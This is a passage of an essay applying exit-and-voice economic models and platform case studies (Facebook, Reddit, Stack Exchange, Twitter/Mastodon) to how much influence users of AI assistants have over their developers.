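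In the last row, silence is a bad sign, because the members don't organise when the leaders would lose little if members left. Chatbot users who pay nothing and cost money to serve are in roughly the same position.

Loyalty can help or hurt members. If those in the first row were so attached to the organisation that leaving was worth only $10 to them, they would still organise, but they would end up with $20 instead of $25 because the leaders could take advantage of their reluctance to go. If loyalty instead made them more willing to do the work of organising, and so cut *g* to $10, they would end up with $35.

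Leaders always gain by making it harder for members to organise. Blocking exit is riskier because, although it lets leaders offer members less, it also gives members more reason to organise. This helps explain why a government might imprison dissidents while letting others emigrate.

In Gehlbach's model, members are identical, know everything relevant, and organise whenever doing so would benefit them as a group. Nobody leaves, because the leaders always offer enough to prevent it. The model therefore can't show what happens when the best critics leave first, or when members are tempted to let someone else do the organising.

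*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* is more pessimistic about powerless users. Suppose a company gains $10 from a change that costs its users $10. Complaining costs them $2, and leaving would make them $3 better off than accepting the change. Keeping them is worth $15 to the company. If it ignores their complaint, they leave, and it keeps the $10 but loses the $15, so it should reverse the change.

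If leaving would instead make the users $3 worse off, the company knows they will stay, so it can ignore them and keep all $25. It can also ignore them if their business is worth only $8, because the change brings in more than that. In this model, a complaint works only if the users would leave and the company would lose more from their leaving than it gains from the change.

In Gehlbach's model, organised members do better than this. Even if leaving is worth nothing to them, they get $35 before the cost of organising, because if talks fail, everyone leaves and the leaders lose heavily. This assumes the members would carry out their threat to leave.

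Neither model covers influence that doesn't depend on leaving at all. A prisoner can't leave, but can sue the prison and win.

### When a vote does more than a boycott

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares boycotts and divestment with shareholder votes, and finds that votes usually work better. In its model, each company can pay to stop polluting. Some people care only about themselves, while others also give some weight to everyone else's welfare.

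The main example is DuPont. In 1984 the company could have spent about $19 million to burn a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River, where it would do about $350 million of harm. Someone with $500,000 spread across the American stock market owns roughly a hundred-millionth of each company, so their share of the cost of burning it would be 19 cents. Anyone who cares even slightly about other people should vote to burn it. If most shareholders do, the rest have to pay their share too.

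A boycott has no such hold over people who don't join. When boycotters stop buying from polluting companies, those companies' products get cheaper and other customers buy more of them. The number of companies that clean up is

*v* · *N* − *z* · *v* · (1 − *v*)

where *v* is the share of customers who boycott, *N* is the number of companies, and *z* is larger when cleaning up is expensive or when other customers readily buy what the boycotters leave. With 100 companies and an illustrative *z* of 50, a boycott by 20% of customers makes only 12 companies clean up. A boycott by 60% makes 48 do so.

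A boycott also depends on people caring enough about strangers to join. If every company faced DuPont's costs, nobody would boycott unless some people gave strangers' welfare at least 4% of the weight they gave their own. A boycott can also do harm, because people may be willing to force a clean-up that costs more than the damage it prevents.

These results depend on shareholders having a binding vote. Chatbot users don't have one, so the model is much better evidence for giving people votes than for encouraging them to complain. Even shareholders may have little power when founders own special shares that give them most of the votes, as at Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company. If most shareholders are selfish, a boycott does at least as well as a vote.

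Broccardo and colleagues admit that their model leaves out publicity. Boycotts generate more of it, because news outlets can report a boycott every time somebody famous joins but might report a shareholder vote only twice. The model also treats workers who refuse to work for a polluting company much like boycotting customers, except that highly qualified workers may be harder to replace. That difference fits the signs that OpenAI's staff did more than its departing subscribers to change the Pentagon contract.

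### Why users lose influence as a platform grows

Online platforms are a good test of these ideas because users can often complain in public but can't easily take their friends with them when they leave. *Institutional Change on Digital Platforms* (Steinsson, 2025) compares Facebook, Wikipedia, Reddit and Digg, an older link-sharing site. It argues that a young platform has to please its users, while an established one mainly has to worry about businesses and governments.

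Network effects make a service more valuable to each person as more people use it, so people may stay even when a rival is better. Suppose you have 40 contacts on a social network and value each at 50 cents a month. A rival network is worth $4 a month more to you, leaving contacts aside, but none of your contacts use it. If you moved alone, you would lose contact worth $20 a month. You would gain by moving only after more than 16 of them had moved, and each of them has the same problem.

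Facebook gave way repeatedly when it was young. In 2006 more than 700,000 users joined protest groups against its new news feed, and Mark Zuckerberg promised better privacy controls within days. In 2007 Facebook began showing people's purchases to their friends, then backed down in less than a month. (It went on collecting the data, so the concession was smaller than it looked.)

Facebook's internal messages are better evidence, because they show what managers were worried about. By 2011 its main competitor, Myspace, was collapsing, and Facebook had begun to stop people removing their names from photos. It shelved the change when it learned that Google was about to launch a rival, Google+, so users kept this ability without anyone having to leave. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, wrote: "For the first time, we have real competition".

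Users can keep their influence if they secure it early. In 2002 a group of Spanish Wikipedia editors feared the site would carry advertisements, so they copied it and set up their own encyclopedia. Six months later, their version had about six times as many entries as the original. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, promised not to run advertisements, and most of the editors later returned. Conservative critics who set up rival encyclopedias in 2006 had no such effect. Wikipedia was much larger by then, and few of its established editors joined the rival encyclopedias.

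Digg misjudged its users in 2010 when it ignored its top contributors' objections to a redesign, and many users moved to Reddit together. But according to figures Steinsson gives, Reddit had already overtaken Digg that May, about three months before the redesign, so the redesign can't explain the whole move.

Four platforms are too few to establish a general rule, and other things changed as they grew. Facebook, for example, became profitable and had more revenue to protect. Still, the photo episode is hard to explain unless competition mattered.

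### Five attempts to influence a large platform

| Case | Participation | Duration | Demand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook's user votes, 2009–2012 | About 0.3% of users in the first vote, under 0.1% in the last | Three votes of about a week each | In the last vote, to keep the voting system | Facebook abolished it |
| Advertisers' boycott of Facebook, 2020 | More than 1,000 advertisers | Mainly the month of July | Stronger action against hate speech | Wider bans, with exceptions for politicians |
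| Moves from Twitter to Mastodon and Bluesky, 2022–2024 | Mastodon reached about 2.5 million monthly users, and Bluesky over 20 million accounts | Waves of a few weeks over two years | None in common | No change of course |
| Reddit blackout, 2023 | More than 8,000 forums | 48 hours from 12 June, longer for some | Affordable access for independent apps | A few exemptions, but the new prices stayed |
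| Stack Exchange strike, 2023 | More than 1,000 signatories, including over 100 moderators | 5 June to early August | Freedom to remove AI-written answers, open data and consultation | A negotiated agreement |

Facebook introduced user votes after users protested against new terms of service in 2009. It promised to follow the result if 30% of active users took part. Most of those who voted that April supported Facebook's revised terms, so the company could easily accept the result.

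Facebook's last user vote, in December 2012, was on whether to abolish such votes. About 88% of voters opposed abolition, but only about 670,000 people voted, less than 0.1% of Facebook's billion users. Facebook's rule required 300 million votes for the result to be binding.

Steinsson thinks Facebook used the votes mainly to find out what might make people leave. Facebook abolished them in the same year it found, through its own research, that Google+ was no longer a serious competitor. The timing fits the claim that companies listen only when users can leave, but the threshold had made the votes nearly powerless from the start.

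### Did advertisers have more power?

Civil rights groups organised the 2020 boycott, Stop Hate for Profit, which asked companies not to advertise on Facebook in July. On 26 June, Unilever announced that it would stop advertising there for the rest of the year. Facebook widened its ban on hateful advertisements the same day, before the boycott was due to start.

Steinsson takes this quick response to show that businesses keep their influence over a platform after users have lost theirs. But Facebook conceded little, which makes the example less impressive. It let prominent politicians keep posting things it would have removed from other people's accounts, and it did not meet most of the organisers' demands.

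The boycott also did little damage to sales. Facebook's revenue in the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier. The company had millions of advertisers, and the research firm Pathmatics estimated that the hundred largest had supplied only about 6% of its advertising revenue in 2019. Bad publicity and the risk of regulation probably mattered more than the lost advertisements.

Advertisers had even less success with Twitter. Many left after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, and in 2024 the company, by then called X, sued some of them. An owner willing to lose money can ignore businesses as well as users, much as Nigeria's railway managers could.

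### Why one strike won more than the other

Both volunteer protests of 2023 were related to AI. Reddit decided to charge outside apps for using its API, partly to stop AI companies from taking its data for free. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, said access would cost about $20 million a year at the new prices.

Moderators protested by making their forums private. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, compared them to "landed gentry" and threatened to replace those who kept their forums closed. Reddit exempted some accessibility apps and moderation tools, but Apollo shut down at the end of June.

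The moderators had announced that most forums would close for only two days, so Reddit could wait. The moderators also had nowhere comparable to take their communities. Reddit had a lot to lose by giving way, since it was about to start licensing its data. Many ordinary users didn't use the outside apps and had little reason to support the protest.

Reddit's moderators had been more successful in their 2015 revolt, which began over the dismissal of a popular employee. Steinsson suggests that people can organise more easily around a simple demand like the chief executive's resignation than around detailed rules. Replacing a chief executive also doesn't require a company to abandon a source of income.

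Stack Exchange runs question-and-answer sites, including Stack Overflow, where programmers help one another. In May 2023 the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most answers they suspected AI had written, because it thought they were wrongly accusing too many people. Moderators and other users stopped much of their work the following week. They wanted the company to withdraw the policy and resume publishing copies of the sites' content for anyone to use.

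After about two months, the company agreed to adopt standards for removing AI-written answers, keep publishing the data, and consult moderators about later changes. In 2024 it weakened the agreement on data by requiring people who downloaded the files to agree not to use them for training large language models.

The Community Data Science Collective's *AI Didn't Start the Fire* describes research based on more than 2,000 messages and 14 interviews. Many participants had felt ignored for years, and the AI policy was only the latest example. Some left for good, a few of them for Codidact, a smaller, community-governed site. Others stayed and organised, so exit and voice increased together, as they had in East Germany.

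Codidact was far too small to replace Stack Overflow, so the strikers won without a strong alternative. The company needed their work and couldn't easily get it elsewhere. This counts against the strictest version of the claim that complaints work only when backed by a threat to leave. But it doesn't show that complaints alone were enough, because the strikers had also stopped working.

### The people who left Twitter

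Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, grew from about 300,000 monthly users to 2.5 million in the weeks after Musk took over Twitter, but had lost roughly a million of them by early 2023. Bluesky, a newer service that works much like Twitter, grew fastest after the American election of November 2024.

Sætra (2024), in *Leaving X*, thinks most people who moved to Bluesky were tired of hostility and of an algorithm that rewarded it, and were not just avoiding opinions they disliked. They had no shared demand for X to meet, and its owner may have been glad to see some of them go. Critics quoted in the debate worried that the people who left would talk only to one another and that X would become more one-sided, which is the old worry about losing the best critics.

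Researchers who tracked 136,009 people moving from Twitter to Mastodon found that their social networks strongly influenced the move, as the theory of network effects predicts. Asparouhova's *No exit*, an essay on social media, argues that people who dislike a platform but can't leave without losing their contacts turn to outrage instead. If that is right, a platform can be full of complaints because its users have little power.

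On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp all stopped working for about six hours, which let researchers see what people do when everyone has to leave at once. *User Behavior in Digital Markets* (Valet, 2026) reports a study that tracked people's devices in the United States and Spain. People who already used other services moved to them at roughly ten times the rate of people who didn't. Coordination was hardly a problem that day, since nobody's friends were on Facebook either, so not knowing the alternatives seems to be a separate obstacle to leaving.

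After a forced six-hour exit from Meta's services, the heaviest users spent a smaller share of their time on them over the next four weeks, apparently because some had discovered that they liked something else.

### What is different about AI assistants

A person can leave ChatGPT without persuading anyone else to leave. If a rival assistant is worth $4 a month more to them, they gain $48 over a year, minus the cost of switching, without having to wait for 16 other people.

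AI developers do benefit from size in another way, because more users produce more conversations and ratings to learn from, much as more searches helped Google improve its results. This can widen a developer's lead in quality, but a user who prefers a smaller rival can switch without any immediate loss.

The main obstacles to leaving are an assistant's stored memory of the user and its connections to software at work. These obstacles depend much more on how long and how deeply someone has used the assistant than on the developer's size. Someone who joined ChatGPT last week can leave easily despite its hundreds of millions of users, while someone with two years of history on a tiny rival may feel stuck. A developer could therefore treat new users well and still neglect long-time ones.

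Some of the coordination problem returns at work. If a team keeps shared projects and instructions in one assistant, a member who switches alone loses access to them or has to maintain two sets. But an employer can move the whole team at once, which no individual can do for a group of friends on Facebook.

| Lesson from platforms | Does it depend on network effects? | For AI assistants |
| --- | --- | --- |
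| Users lose influence as the platform grows | Mostly | Weaker, except where memory or work connections build up |
| People must leave together | Yes | Applies mainly to teams with shared work |
| A new competitor makes the company more careful | No, though network effects make such competitors rare | Applies while rivals are good and behave differently |
| Volunteers can win by stopping work | No | Hardly applies, because users don't run the service |
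| A high turnout rule can make a vote worthless | No | Applies to any vote a developer might offer |
| Users should secure binding rules early | Partly | Applies while developers still have to compete for users |

Steinsson limits the theory to digital platforms and warns that it might hold only where users supply the content for free. Chatbot users supply some data, but most come for the model's answers, not one another's posts. So there is no good reason to expect AI developers to stop listening to users just because the developers have grown large.

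Users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT also lack the strongest tool that Reddit's moderators had, the ability to switch off a part of the service that other people want. Those who can do something similar are mostly the developers' employees and businesses that build products on the models.

AI users have an advantage over users of social platforms because they mostly complain outside the product. Someone who cancels ChatGPT can still criticise OpenAI on Reddit, whereas leaving Reddit means losing the forum where they were organising. The example of 1,000 users therefore exaggerates how much voice is lost when an AI developer's critics leave. People who cancel do gradually lose first-hand knowledge of the product, and they can no longer threaten to cancel.

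People who regularly use two assistants can avoid this, because they still use the first one enough to know what is wrong with it and can credibly offer to come back. Evidence from the Facebook outage suggests they would also find it much easier to leave altogether.

Competition can also help people who never switch. Facebook did not change its photo rules because users might have gone to Google+, and everyone kept the right to remove their name from photos. An AI developer can make a similar concession by setting a default that applies to all its users. But if it can recognise which users are about to leave, it can offer a discount or a different setting only to them and give nothing to those who stay.
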